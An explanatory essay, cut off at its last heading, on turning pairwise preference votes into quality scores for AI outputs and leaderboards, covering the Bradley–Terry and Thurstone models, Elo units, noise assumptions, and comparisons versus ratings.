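# Recovering quality scores for AI outputs from pairwise comparisons, and the effect of which pairs are compared

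## How comparisons become scores

Pairwise comparison measures quality by having a judge look at two things at a time and pick the better one. On Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots, a visitor types a request (say, a packing list for a week in Norway in March) and gets answers from two anonymous AI models. The visitor votes for the better answer and only then learns which models they were. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain that they ask for votes instead of absolute scores because it is hard to get so many users to apply the same grading rubric. By January 2024 they had collected around 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 users.

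A vote like this carries only ordinal information, meaning that it records which of two items is better but not by how much. (An item is whatever receives a score, either a single AI output or a whole AI system.) A visitor who finds one packing list slightly tidier casts the same vote as a visitor who finds the other list useless. Yet Arena, the organisation behind the site, turns these votes into numerical ratings. In December 2023, it rated two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 1201 and 1152. Reading the 49-point gap as an amount treats the ratings as cardinal scores, which are numbers whose differences have meaning, so that a gap of 2 is twice a gap of 1. The votes do not record amounts, so a statistical model has to supply them.

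AI developers use such scores in two main settings, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) distinguish in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* by what is compared. Comparisons of single responses are used to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score that can guide the training of another model. When whole AI systems are compared, the result is a leaderboard. AI models can also act as judges. In the GDPval-AA test, described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, AI systems carry out 220 professional tasks, and one of three other AI models judges each comparison.

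These scores raise two questions. The first is whether a gap of 200 points measures how much better one item is or only shows which is better. The second is whether the items would have received the same scores, or even the same ranks, if the organisers had compared different pairs, or the same pairs in different proportions.

### Thurstone's inconsistent judge

In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone showed how to derive quantities from preferences alone in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. He started from the fact that judges are inconsistent. A person who compares the same two handwriting specimens on several occasions will sometimes prefer the first and sometimes the second. Thurstone inferred that the excellence a judge perceives in a specimen fluctuates around a typical value, and that the judge picks whichever specimen looks better at that moment. The closer the two typical values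 are, the more often the fluctuations reverse the choice. The proportion of judgements that favour one specimen therefore gives the distance between the typical values, with the size of the fluctuations as the unit.

In the simplest version, every specimen fluctuates independently, by the same amount, along a bell curve. The difference between two such fluctuating values has a spread √2 times as large as either one, which gives the rule

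distance = 1.414 × x

where x is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the observed proportion on a bell curve. If judges prefer A to B 76% of the time, x is 0.71 and the distance is 1.00. The typical values of A and B then lie one standard deviation of perceived quality apart.

Thurstone recommended this version only for "rather coarse scaling" and called the psychological scale "at best an artificial construct". He had in mind a single judge who makes the same comparison many times. He thought the method would also work for a group in which each person judges once, provided that prejudices for or against particular features did not split the group. On a site like Chatbot Arena, votes come from many users asking their own questions, so the "fluctuation" includes disagreement between people and variation between questions, as well as changes in one person's judgment.

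### The Bradley–Terry model

Most AI scoring uses a close relative of Thurstone's model. In the Bradley–Terry model each item i has a single score sᵢ. The win probability, the chance that a judge prefers item i to item j when comparing the two, depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

Equal scores give a win probability of 0.5. A lead of 1 gives 0.73, a lead of 2 gives 0.88 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Turned round, the formula reads

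sᵢ − sⱼ = ln( P / (1 − P) )

so the gap is the natural logarithm of the odds. Its unit is the logit.

Ernst Zermelo developed the Bradley–Terry model in the 1920s to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects the arguments that lead to it. One starts from Thurstone's idea that perceived quality fluctuates. If the fluctuations follow a bell curve, the result is Thurstone's model, and if they follow a skewed curve called the Gumbel distribution, the result is the Bradley–Terry model. The two models usually give very similar fits, but the choice of link function, the curve that turns a score difference into a win probability, affects what a given difference means.

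The model assumes that odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. Suppose A beats B in 76 of 100 comparisons, which makes the odds 76/24, or 3.17 to 1, and B beats C in 60 of 100, which makes the odds 1.5 to 1. Under the model, the odds of A beating C are then 3.17 × 1.5 = 4.75 to 1, a win probability of 0.83, even though nobody has compared A with C. This assumption lets the model describe the win probabilities for all 1,225 pairs of fifty AI systems with 49 free numbers. It is a strong assumption, however, and real preferences can violate it.

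### How the fit works

The scores come from the votes by maximum likelihood. Take any candidate set of scores, use the formula to work out how probable the actual votes would have been under it, and keep the set that makes them most probable. Multiplying thousands of probabilities is awkward, so in practice one adds their logarithms. Write cᵢⱼ for the number of times i beat j. If the votes are independent of one another, the log-likelihood is

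ℓ(s) = Σ [ cᵢⱼ ln P(i beats j) + cⱼᵢ ln P(j beats i) ]

with one term for each pair of items. Both Arena and Artificial Analysis fit ties into this scheme by counting each one as half a win for either side.

With only A and B and their 76–24 record, one can follow the search by hand. A gap of 0 gives a log-likelihood of −69.3. A gap of 2 logits does better, at −60.7, but overshoots. The maximum, −55.1, lies at

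ln(0.76 / 0.24) = 1.15 logits

which is the gap at which the model's win probability equals the observed 76%.

With more items, the scores usually cannot match every pair's results exactly, because each score applies to several pairs at once. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to one item's score equals that item's observed wins minus its expected wins under the model, given the opponents it met and how often it met them. At the maximum every slope is zero, so the fitted scores make each item's expected number of wins equal its observed number. Hamilton and colleagues call this the retrodictive criterion, and report the intuitive defence that it would be odd to say, from the results alone, that a team should have won more games than it did. They add that this defence neglects the bias that a finite number of results can introduce.

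Take A, B and C again, with 100 comparisons of A against B, 100 of B against C, and none of A against C. A has 76 wins, B has 24 + 60 = 84, and C has 40. If all three scores start at zero, the expected wins are 50 for A, 100 for B (which took part in 200 comparisons) and 50 for C. A's score therefore rises and the other two fall. B's falls faster at first, because B is 16 wins short of its expected total and C is only 10 short. But as A's score rises relative to B's, B's expected wins drop below 84, and its score starts to recover. The fit settles with A 1.15 logits above B and B 0.41 above C.

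Once the schedule of comparisons is fixed, the fitted scores depend only on each item's total number of wins. A win over a strong opponent adds as much to that total as a win over a weak one. Opponent strength affects the scores through the expected number of wins, so an item compared with strong opponents needs fewer wins to get a high score.

### Elo points and the arbitrary zero

Leaderboards usually report Elo points, named after Arpad Elo's chess rating system, rather than logits. One logit equals 400/ln(10), or about 174, Elo points. *PsychePass* (2026), a tournament that rates language models as therapists, uses this factor. A's lead of 1.15 logits over B becomes 200 points. This is consistent with the *Rating Regulations* (2023) of FIDE, the international chess federation, in which a lead of 198 to 206 points corresponds to an expected score of 0.76. The 49 points between the two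 versions of GPT-4 correspond to a win probability of about 57%. If an item wins every comparison, its odds of winning are infinite, and so is the fitted gap. FIDE calls the difference "necessarily indeterminate" for a perfect score and lists it as 800.

The zero of the scale is a matter of convention. Adding 1,000 to every score leaves each difference sᵢ − sⱼ unchanged, so every win probability and the likelihood of the votes also stay the same. Statisticians say that the comparisons identify the scores only up to an added constant, meaning that even unlimited votes could not determine that constant. Chiang and colleagues set one model's score to 0 in their formula, and a common alternative is to make all the scores add up to 0. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, call the rescaling that puts Arena's figures in the range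 of chess ratings "purely cosmetic".

The anchor is a loose convention, and Artificial Analysis uses different ones for different tests. It sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600 points on GDPval-AA and GPT-5.5 at 1000 points on AA-Briefcase. A system that scores 1300 on both is therefore below DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the first test and above GPT-5.5 on the second. Only differences between scores in the same list can be informative. Ratios are not informative because they change when the zero shifts. An item with 1600 points is therefore not 1.6 times as good as one with 1000.

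### Batch fits and running updates

The word "Elo" causes some confusion, because it names both the units and an older procedure for computing ratings. *PsychePass* and Artificial Analysis both publish "Elo" figures that come from a Bradley–Terry fit to all their comparisons at once, a batch fit. Elo's own procedure is sequential. After each game, it changes a player's rating by

K × (result − expected result)

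where the result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and the constant K sets the size of the steps. FIDE uses a K of 40 for newcomers, 20 for most established players and 10 for those who have reached 2400.

The two procedures are closely related mathematically. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, compare the update rule with the slope of the log-likelihood and find the same expression in both, the observed result minus the expected result. *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (2019) contains the same derivation. A sequential update adjusts the scores once per vote, in the direction that makes that vote more likely, while a batch fit uses all the votes together and keeps adjusting the scores until the likelihood reaches its maximum.

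The order of the votes affects a sequential rating but not a batch fit. Suppose A and B both start at 1000 with K = 20, and each wins once. If A wins first, A rises to 1010 and B falls to 990. B then wins as the slight underdog, so it gains a little more than 10 points and finishes at 1000.6, with A at 999.4. If B wins first, A finishes ahead. A batch fit gives them equal scores in either case. The difference is tiny here, but it grows with K, and a sequential rating keeps moving no matter how many votes arrive.

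For chess players that restlessness is useful, because players improve and decline and recent games ought to count for more. A language model with fixed weights does neither. Arena began with sequential ratings, found that they varied considerably, and switched to a batch Bradley–Terry fit in December 2023. It gave two reasons: it holds the complete record of votes, and most of the models it rates do not change. (Companies do sometimes alter a hosted model without notice, so Arena tries to pin down the exact version.)

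### Who met whom

Any such fit uses a table of win probabilities, with one entry for each ordered pair of items, estimated from the observed win rates. A second table gives the pair frequencies, which are how often each pair is compared. The comparison graph represents this second table as a network, with items as nodes and a link between any two items that a judge has compared. In the running example, the graph is a chain, A–B–C, with 100 comparisons on each link.

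The Borda score is a simpler summary than a fitted score. It is an item's average win probability against all the other items, each counted equally. It resembles the share of comparisons the item has won, but the two can differ a good deal, as the example shows. Entries marked with an asterisk are the model's predictions for the pair that nobody compared, and B is set to 1000 in the Elo column.

| Item | against A | against B | against C | Share of its comparisons won | Borda score | Elo points |
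|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.76 | 0.83* | 76% | 0.79 | 1200 |
| B | 0.24 | – | 0.60 | 42% | 0.42 | 1000 |
| C | 0.17* | 0.40 | – | 40% | 0.29 | 930 |

B and C won nearly the same share of their comparisons, but C's share is as high as 40% only because it was never compared with A. The Borda score, which averages an item's probability of beating each of the others, lowers C to 0.29. That score depends on the 0.17 in C's row, its estimated probability of beating A, which is inferred from the other comparisons by assuming that odds multiply.

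## What win rates reveal about the size of a quality difference

In the running example, A beat B in 76 of 100 comparisons, which the Bradley–Terry model converts to a lead of 200 Elo points. This conversion relies on an assumption about how judges err, so the 200 points measure the size of the quality difference only as far as that assumption holds.

### Perfect judges would reveal only the order

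If judges always picked the better item, even unlimited comparisons would reveal only the order of the items. Suppose A beat B every time and B beat C every time. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 would reproduce every vote, but so would 100, 2 and 1, or any other scores in the same order.

Oddly, it is the judges' inconsistency that makes sizes visible, as it did for Thurstone. Write F for the link function, so that

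P(i beats j) = F(sᵢ − sⱼ)

An analyst who knows F, and knows that it always rises, can run it backwards:

sᵢ − sⱼ = F⁻¹( P(i beats j) )

For the logistic curve, this is the log-odds formula. The comparisons then identify every item's score up to one added constant if the comparison graph is connected, meaning that a path of compared pairs joins any two items. Fang and colleagues note that this holds for every model in which the score difference determines the win probability.

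The unit of the scores comes from the noise in the judging. If the scores and the judges' fluctuations all became ten times as large, no win probability would change. The Bradley–Terry model fixes the unit by giving the noise a standard size. In a single comparison, the difference between the two outputs' fluctuations has a standard deviation of π/√3, or about 1.81 logits. A's lead over B of 200 Elo points, or 1.15 logits, is therefore 0.64 of that standard deviation. This lead measures A's typical advantage only relative to how much the judgments fluctuate.

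### What the choice of curve contributes

Any link function can fit the win rate of a single pair of items exactly, because some gap in quality scores will give a 76% win rate under each of them. The functions differ in how large they make one gap relative to another, as the table shows for three of them. The logistic curve belongs to the Bradley–Terry model and the normal curve to Thurstone's. The third comes from a family due to Stern, which Yamasaki (2026), in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, describes as a race in which two players earn points at random, at rates that depend on their quality scores, and the first to reach a set number of points wins. A race to one point gives the logistic curve again, so the table uses a race to two.

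| Link function | Chance that A beats C, if A beats B and B beats C at 76% | Gap at a 60% win rate (gap at 76% = 1) | Gap at a 99% win rate (gap at 76% = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 90.9% | 0.35 | 4.0 |
| Race to two points | 91.5% | 0.36 | 3.6 |
| Normal | 92.1% | 0.36 | 3.3 |

The curves agree closely for win rates near 50% but diverge at more extreme ones, as the last column shows. A 99% win rate can represent four times the quality gap of a 76% win rate or only 3.3 times, depending on which curve the analyst chose before looking at any votes.

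Votes on A against C could in principle help choose between the curves, which predict win rates of 90.9% and 92.1%. Because these differ by only 1.2 percentage points, judges would have to compare A with C more than 2,000 times before two standard errors of the observed win rate were that small, even if the two 76% figures were exact. Most pairs on a leaderboard have far fewer votes.

### A scale without a chosen curve

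An analyst can sometimes get a cardinal scale from win probabilities without assuming any particular curve. Gérard Debreu gave two conditions for this in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958). *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets* (Ryan, 2015) restates them.

The quadruple condition concerns any four items a, b, c and d. It requires that

P(a beats b) ≥ P(c beats d) exactly when P(a beats c) ≥ P(b beats d)

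This must hold if win probabilities follow score differences, because sₐ − s_b ≥ s_c − s_d rearranges to sₐ − s_c ≥ s_b − s_d. The solvability condition requires enough items that, whenever a beats b with probability at least π and beats c with probability at most π, a beats some item e with probability exactly π.

When both conditions hold, there are scores for which a larger win probability always goes with a larger gap. If A beats B 76% of the time, B beats C 76% of the time, and so on down a chain of items, then each step is the same length, and an item five steps below A is five times as far away as B. This doesn't require assuming that F is logistic, because its values can be measured. For example, comparing A directly with C gives the value of F at two steps.

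Ryan reports that the quadruple condition alone is not sufficient, as Scott proved in 1964, and that solvability in effect requires a rich set of alternatives. The possible answers to a prompt may come close to such a set, but fifty AI systems on a leaderboard are too few.

Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 76% of the time and A beats C 85% of the time. If we know only that the curve relating quality gap to win rate rises, we can conclude that the gap between B and C is larger than the gap between A and B, but not how much larger. The smaller gap could be 1% of the larger one or 99% of it, because a rising curve can fit all three win rates in either case. Some of these curves look very strange, but they are all consistent with the votes. Comparing more items adds more inequalities, which narrows the range.

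Ryan also constructs a case in which the order is perfectly consistent but no scale of differences exists. The win probability rises in a straight line with the gap in underlying value until it reaches 75%, then stays there for all larger gaps. For example, three items might have underlying values of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.25. The first beats the second 55% of the time, so it is better, yet both beat the third 75% of the time. If equal win probabilities meant equal gaps, the first two items would have to be equally good, which contradicts the 55%.

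### Estimating the curve from data

Statisticians have recently tried to estimate the scores without assuming the shape of the curve. Song, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates*, do not specify the distribution of the noise. Multiplying all the scores and the noise by the same positive number then changes no outcome, so the data can identify the scores only up to shift and scale. That would be enough to say that one gap is twice another. But to identify the scores even to that extent, their method needs more than the votes. It also requires a measured variable that affects the outcome by a constant amount per unit, varies continuously and is independent of the noise.

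For example, suppose a website delays one of the two answers by a random number of seconds, and each second of delay lowers users' opinion of that answer by the same amount. If A and B split the votes evenly when A arrives four seconds late, A's lead over B is equivalent to four seconds of delay. If B and C split the votes evenly when B arrives two seconds late, B's lead over C is half as large. We can therefore measure quality differences in seconds of delay, without using the logistic curve.

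The variable also has to range widely enough, and its range has to include values that leave the outcome in doubt. Song and colleagues give an example in which the variable is always between 2 and 5 or between −5 and −2, while the noise is never larger than 1 in either direction. The variable then decides every comparison. Any lead between 0 and 1 produces the same results, so we couldn't tell these leads apart with any amount of data. On the imaginary website, this would happen if the delays were so long that users always voted for whichever answer came first.

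Yamasaki's isotonic Bradley–Terry model estimates the curve relating score gaps to win rates without using an outside variable. It starts with a standard curve, such as the logistic, and fits the scores. It then sorts the compared pairs by score gap and replaces the curve with the best-fitting one that never falls as the gap grows, averaging neighbouring win rates that are out of order. It adjusts the scores to fit the new curve, and repeats. No round makes the fit worse, but the procedure can stop short of the best possible fit. Yamasaki reports that the method can improve predictions and rankings for simulated data and for football, baseball and tennis results.

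Those improvements concern win probabilities and order, and I see no reason to trust the gaps any more than before.

In the three-item case above, the first learned curve passes exactly through all three win rates. The fit can't improve further, so the scores keep the spacing that the logistic starting curve gave them. The learned curve can also have flat stretches, where items with different scores have the same predicted win rate, so Yamasaki ranks items by Borda score instead of by fitted score.

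### When the more frequent winner is worse on average

Even when the curve relating win probabilities to quality gaps is known and the fit is exact, the result can measure something other than what the reader wants. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) shows this with three imaginary robot control programs. Each attempt at a task earns a score between 0 and 1 for the share of ten subgoals completed, and the attempt with the higher score always wins the comparison, so there are no errors of judgement.

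- The steady program scores 0.8 or 0.9, equally often. Its mean is 0.85.
- The erratic program scores 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise 0. Its mean is 0.70.
- The weak program scores 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0. Its mean is 0.30.

The erratic program beats the steady one whenever it completes the task, which is 70% of the time. If these are the only two programs under comparison, the Bradley–Terry model reproduces the 70% exactly and puts the erratic program 0.85 logits, or 147 Elo points, ahead. Yet its mean score is lower by 0.15. When it wins, it wins by 0.15 on average, and when it loses, it loses by 0.85:

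0.7 × 0.15 − 0.3 × 0.85 = −0.15

A vote records the sign of each difference and drops the size, so the heavy defeats count no more than the narrow victories.

Adding the weak program does not correct the order. The steady program beats it 70% of the time. The erratic program beats it in 49% of comparisons, loses 9% and ties 42%, which comes to 70% once the ties are split. All three pairs therefore stand at 70 to 30. No set of Bradley–Terry scores can fit all three results, because two 70% win rates in a chain imply that the erratic program beats the weak one 84% of the time. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best-fitting scores place the erratic program 100 points above the steady one and the steady one 100 points above the weak one. Badithela and colleagues added a bootstrap correction, which resamples the data to guard against chance errors, and found that the procedure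 still became more confident in the wrong order as comparisons accumulated.

"Wrong" here means wrong about the mean. The 70% figure is relevant to someone who runs both programs and keeps only the better attempt each time, but it misleads someone who has to use every attempt. Badithela and colleagues recommend ranking robots by measured performance wherever a measurement exists, and they accept that comparisons add something for chatbots, where no precise shared measure is available. That is reasonable, but without such a measure, a chatbot leaderboard has no true scores that would expose a reversal like this one.

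### Unequal noise

The Bradley–Terry model gives every item and every judge the same amount of noise. Suppose instead that A and B are each one unit better than C on average, but the quality of their answers varies by different amounts. The fluctuations are independent and bell-shaped, with a standard deviation of 1 for A and C and 2 for B. A then beats C 76% of the time, and B beats C 67% of the time. Converted separately, these win rates give leads of 200 and 125 points, so A appears to be 75 points better than B, even though the two would split the votes evenly in a direct comparison. If C were one unit better than both, B would appear to be 75 points better than A, because a weaker item wins more often when its quality varies more.

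Noise can also depend on the pair. If two answers are identical except that one gets a date wrong, nearly every judge who notices will choose the correct one. The fitted scores will then be enormously far apart, even though the correct answer may be only slightly better. Ryan counts a similar pattern among the main limitations of models based on score differences: in experiments, people rarely choose an option that is plainly worse than the other.

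The score gap between two items depends on the judge's noise as well as the items' quality. Under the logistic curve, halving the judge's noise doubles the gap. A lead of 200 Elo points becomes 400, and the win rate rises from 76% to 90.9%, even though neither item has changed. This is a good reason not to compare gaps from two leaderboards with different judges, even when both report Elo points.

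Careless voting changes the relative sizes of the fitted gaps, even when it preserves their order. If half of all votes are coin flips, a true win rate of 76% shows up as 63%, and one of 99% shows up as 74.5%. The fitted gaps are then 92 and 186 points, a ratio of 2.0, whereas careful votes would have given a ratio of 4.0.

### Average utility and response times

In the robot example, a recorded score showed which program was better on average. *Time will tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) considers choices with no such record. It starts from a result already known in choice theory: without assumptions about the noise, choice frequencies do not reveal even which of two options has the higher average utility (the economist's term for an option's value to the person choosing). The frequencies show how often the difference in utility favours each option, but not how large the difference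 is on those occasions.

Their 2018 working paper illustrates this with a choice between a lottery ticket that has a 1 in 20 chance of paying 20 and a sure payment of 1. The chooser's attitude to risk varies from one occasion to the next. The sure payment is better by 0.83 units of utility when the chooser is most cautious, and the ticket is better by 2.31 when the chooser is boldest. On average, the ticket is better by 0.05, but the chooser picks it only 40% of the time. An analyst who assumed symmetric noise would wrongly conclude that the sure payment has the higher average utility.

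The average difference in this example depends on setting the utility of the sure payment to 1 in every mood. We could equally well set the utility of winning 20 to 1 instead. Every choice would stay the same, but the average difference would become −0.05 and favour the sure payment. "Higher average utility" therefore has a definite meaning only once somebody has put the different moods, or the different people, on a common scale.

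Assumptions about noise can also change what researchers conclude from the same data. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite a 2000 study by Buschena and Zilberman, whose data supported alternatives to the standard theory of choice under risk if the noise was equal everywhere, but gave no reason to abandon that theory if the noise could vary.

Their own remedy is to record how long each choice takes. They assume that people choose faster when the difference in utility is larger, a regularity that psychologists have found in tasks as different as comparing two numbers and picking a favourite colour. Let p be the share of votes that A wins against B, and let H_A(t) and H_B(t) be the shares of A's wins and of B's wins that come within t seconds. If

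p × H_A(t) ≥ (1 − p) × H_B(t) for every t

then A's average utility is at least as high as B's, whatever the shape of the noise. In words, A must be level or ahead among the votes cast so far at every moment on the clock. A time limit of t seconds picks out the votes in which the difference in utility was larger than some amount. If A is never behind, then large differences in A's favour are at least as common as equally large differences in B's favour, for every meaning of "large", and the average cannot favour B.

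Suppose A wins 60 votes to 40. If 20 of A's wins and 15 of B's came in the first five seconds, the condition holds at the five-second mark. If only 10 of A's wins and 25 of B's came that early, it fails. The voters who chose B may then have cared more, and we can't tell from the data which item has the higher average.

With symmetric noise, any win rate above 50% reveals the order, and response times can reveal something about the size of the difference. Suppose Z beats X with probability p and an average lead of v. By symmetry, the difference in utility exceeds 2v as often as it falls below zero, which is 1 − p of the time. If larger differences produce faster choices, the fastest (1 − p)/p of Z's wins are the ones with a difference above 2v. For a win rate of 76%, that is the fastest 32%, and the slowest time in this group corresponds to a difference of 2v. The analyst then finds the same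 cutoff time for Z against Y, using that pair's own win rate. If the time is longer for X than for Y, Z's lead over X is smaller, so X is better than Y, even though nobody has compared the two.

*Who Likes It More?* (Alos Ferrer and Garagnani, 2025) applies response times to surveys, partly to detect cases where a standard analysis may be inadequate. Response times for chatbot votes would be harder to use, because voters spend much of the time reading, and some fast votes probably come from people who have barely read either answer. The theory still holds with extra variation in timing if that variation is independent of the preference, but skimming may well favour particular kinds of answer. Before using an AI judge's running time in this way, someone would have to show that it depends on the difference in quality at all.

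### What different uses require

Choosing the best of several answers to one prompt, or one of several systems that cost the same, requires only a ranking, so the shape of the curve relating quality differences to win rates hardly matters. It does matter whether "best" means winning most often or being best on average. There may also be no single ranking if judges disagree or if preferences form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A.

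A forecast of how often users will prefer one system to another depends on the gap between the systems' scores, but it is not very sensitive to the curve used to calculate that gap. The analyst uses the same curve to turn win rates into scores and scores back into win rates, so much of any error in the curve cancels. The forecast becomes doubtful mainly for pairs much further apart in score than those that judges have compared.

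The sizes of the score gaps have to be meaningful when someone weighs quality against something else. A company might pay twice as much for a system with twice the lead, or an analyst might announce that progress this year was double last year's. Both treat Elo points as amounts, which requires the right curve relating quality differences to win rates and equal noise across items and judges. Even then, the amounts are multiples of the judges' noise, and converting them into money or hours saved takes separate evidence.

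Averaging over prompts is even harder because it requires a common scale. When judges compare only answers to the same prompt, each prompt's scores have their own arbitrary zero. If two systems answer the same prompts, these zeros cancel from the difference between their averages, but differences in units remain. If judges agree more often about which program runs than about which poem is better, an equally valuable improvement will produce a larger score gap on the programming prompt. A system that is slightly better on seven prompts out of ten and much worse on the other three can also win most of the votes and still be worse on average. Ordinal feedback, which records only which answer is preferred, therefore cannot in general identify the best model across prompts, however many votes there are.

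## Choosing between comparisons, ratings and stated strength of preference

Votes don't record how much better one answer is than another, so an obvious remedy is to ask judges directly. A judge could rate each answer from 0 to 100, call one answer "much better" than the other, or name the sum they would pay to get the better one. These replies contain more information than a vote, but whether they lead to better scores depends on how reliably people or AI judges can give them.

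### Why ratings are not automatically more informative

It can seem that ratings should never do worse than comparisons. Ratings of 80 and 60 show which item is better, but the ratings can't be recovered from the order alone. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, states that processing data never adds information to it, so reducing ratings to an order should not improve an estimate.

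Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) point out in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* that the theorem covers only comparisons derived from ratings. Comparing two items directly is a different task from rating each one and subtracting, and people make different errors in it, so it takes an experiment to find out which errors are smaller.

*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) reports seven such experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each experiment randomly assigned 100 workers to either a comparison or a rating version of the same task. The researchers turned the ratings into an order by comparing each worker's answers to consecutive questions, and counted a tie as half an error. Advertising taglines and search results have no correct order, so for those two tasks the "error" is the share of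 answers on which workers disagreed.

| Task | Error, comparisons | Error, ratings | Median time, comparisons | Median time, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
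| Quality of taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparisons had lower error in six of the seven tasks, and workers finished them sooner in every task. The size of the differences is less dependable than their direction. In the 2014 version of the work, ratings of distances had an error of 46% rather than 20%, and comparisons were slightly ahead on taglines. Judging taglines and search results is probably closest to judging AI answers, and on those two tasks the formats' errors differ by only a few points, in opposite directions.

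### When lower noise is enough

A lower error rate does not settle the matter, because a comparison gives at most one bit of information and a rating can give several. Shah and colleagues worked out how the two effects balance. Suppose judges make n judgements, spread evenly over d items, with bell-shaped noise. Each item then receives n/d ratings, and if a single rating has noise of standard deviation σ_r, the average squared error per item is

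σ_r² × d/n

For comparisons with noise σ, the error in the worst case lies between b₁σ² × d/n and b₂σ² × d/n. The factors b₁ and b₂ depend on σ and on how far apart the items' scores can be. Comparisons are therefore certain to have the smaller worst-case error if

b₂σ² < σ_r²

and ratings are certain to have it if b₁σ² > σ_r². The numbers of items and judgements cancel out, so a format that is better for a small study is also better for a large one, once both have enough data for the bounds to hold.

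The condition is nearly useless for calculating which method to choose. With the constants in the 2014 version, b₂ is never below 80, so comparisons are guaranteed to be better only when ratings are at least about nine times as noisy. Ratings are guaranteed to be better only when they have less than a seventieth of the noise of comparisons. Almost any real task falls between these limits, where the theory gives no answer.

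The researchers also fitted scores to the answers of five randomly chosen workers from each group, and repeated this 100 times. For distances, the average squared error was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with ratings. For piano notes, it was 0.444 with comparisons and 0.508 with ratings. For spelling mistakes, where the raw error rates had been close, the two formats tied, at 0.358 and 0.350. Comparisons recovered the order better in all three tasks. Shah and colleagues' practical advice, which holds up better than the formula, is to try both formats on a few items whose true values are known and measure the noise before choosing one.

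### What miscalibrated ratings still contain

Wang and Shah (2018) prove in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* that keeping only the order of each judge's ratings discards useful information, even when nobody knows how each judge uses the scale. Many researchers also distrust ratings because one judge's 7 may be another's 4, so keeping only the order seems safest.

The simplest case has two items and two reviewers, each of whom rates one item, chosen at random. Each reviewer's scale can be distorted in any way, as long as the reviewer would rate a better item higher. No reviewer has seen both items, so an ordinal method has no order to use and can only guess. Choosing the higher-rated item does no better if one reviewer is always more generous than the other. No fixed rule beats guessing for every possible pair of scales.

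A rule that includes some chance does. It picks the item with the higher rating with probability

(1 + w) / 2, where w = gap / (1 + gap)

so that it trusts large gaps more than small ones. Suppose a harsh reviewer would give the better item 0.3 and the worse one 0.1, and a generous reviewer would give them 0.9 and 0.8. If the harsh reviewer gets the better item, the ratings are 0.3 and 0.8. The wrong item leads by 0.5, and the rule picks the right one 33% of the time. If the generous reviewer gets it, the ratings are 0.9 and 0.1. The right item leads by 0.8, and the rule picks it 72% of the time. The average is 53%. This works for any two scales, because a good item raises the rating of whichever reviewer receives it. A misleading lead is therefore always smaller than the correct lead that the opposite assignment would have produced.

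Wang and Shah extend the result to many items, with each reviewer rating two of them. If every order is equally likely beforehand to be the true one, their method recovers the exact order more often than any method that uses only the reviewers' orderings.

The advantage can be tiny, though, and when both reviewers use the same scale, the randomised rule is sometimes wrong, while choosing the higher rating would always be right. The proof also shows an improvement only in recovering the order. If scales can be distorted in any way, the gaps between ratings still do not measure how much better one item is than another. The result does not contradict the Mechanical Turk experiments, because it assumes that a reviewer's ratings and comparisons would agree. Wang and Shah have careful work such as peer review in mind and explicitly exclude quick paid tasks, where that assumption often fails.

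### A spelling fix and a medical correction

Votes record which answer a judge prefers but not by how much, even when the judge is careful. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, describe two improvements. One corrects an obvious spelling mistake in an answer, and the other replaces dangerously wrong medical advice with accurate advice. Judges prefer the improved answer almost every time in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model gives the two improvements the same importance.

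The difference matters to a developer choosing between models that are good at different things, because the model that wins on more prompts can still be worse on average.

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm using only pairwise comparison records, however many there are, can select the developer's most preferred model for every possible preference and every possible set of available models. Each record contains a prompt, two answers and the answer the developer prefers. The proof uses two models, A and B, and two prompts. Two developers both prefer A's answer to the first prompt and B's answer to the second. One cares mainly about the first prompt and so prefers A overall, while the other cares mainly about the second and prefers B. Their records are identical however many comparisons they make, so the algorithm selects the same model for both, which is the wrong model for one of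 them.

The proof is sound, but it doesn't cover all ordinal data. It shows that no method based only on votes between answers to the same prompt is always right, but not how often such methods go wrong. Other ordinal questions would immediately distinguish the two developers, such as "Which of these two prompts would you rather have the better answer to?" or "Which model do you prefer overall?" Whitfill and Slocum note that a judge could take weeks to answer the last question for two real chatbots, and they mention choices between lotteries as another possible way to obtain amounts.

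The theorem also assumes that votes are free of noise, while the Bradley–Terry model uses noise to infer the sizes of quality differences. Whitfill and Slocum give two reasons why using the noise does not help. The first is the spelling example, which is a case of unequal noise and a serious objection. The second is that real datasets usually contain only one comparison of any two answers, so nobody can observe a win rate for that pair. This is weaker than it looks, because a reward model learns from similar pairs together. It can learn how often judges penalise spelling mistakes from a thousand different pairs in which one answer contains a spelling mistake, even if each pair occurs only once. But this pooling cannot separate the spelling fix from the medical correction when both win almost every time.

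### Asking what an improvement is worth

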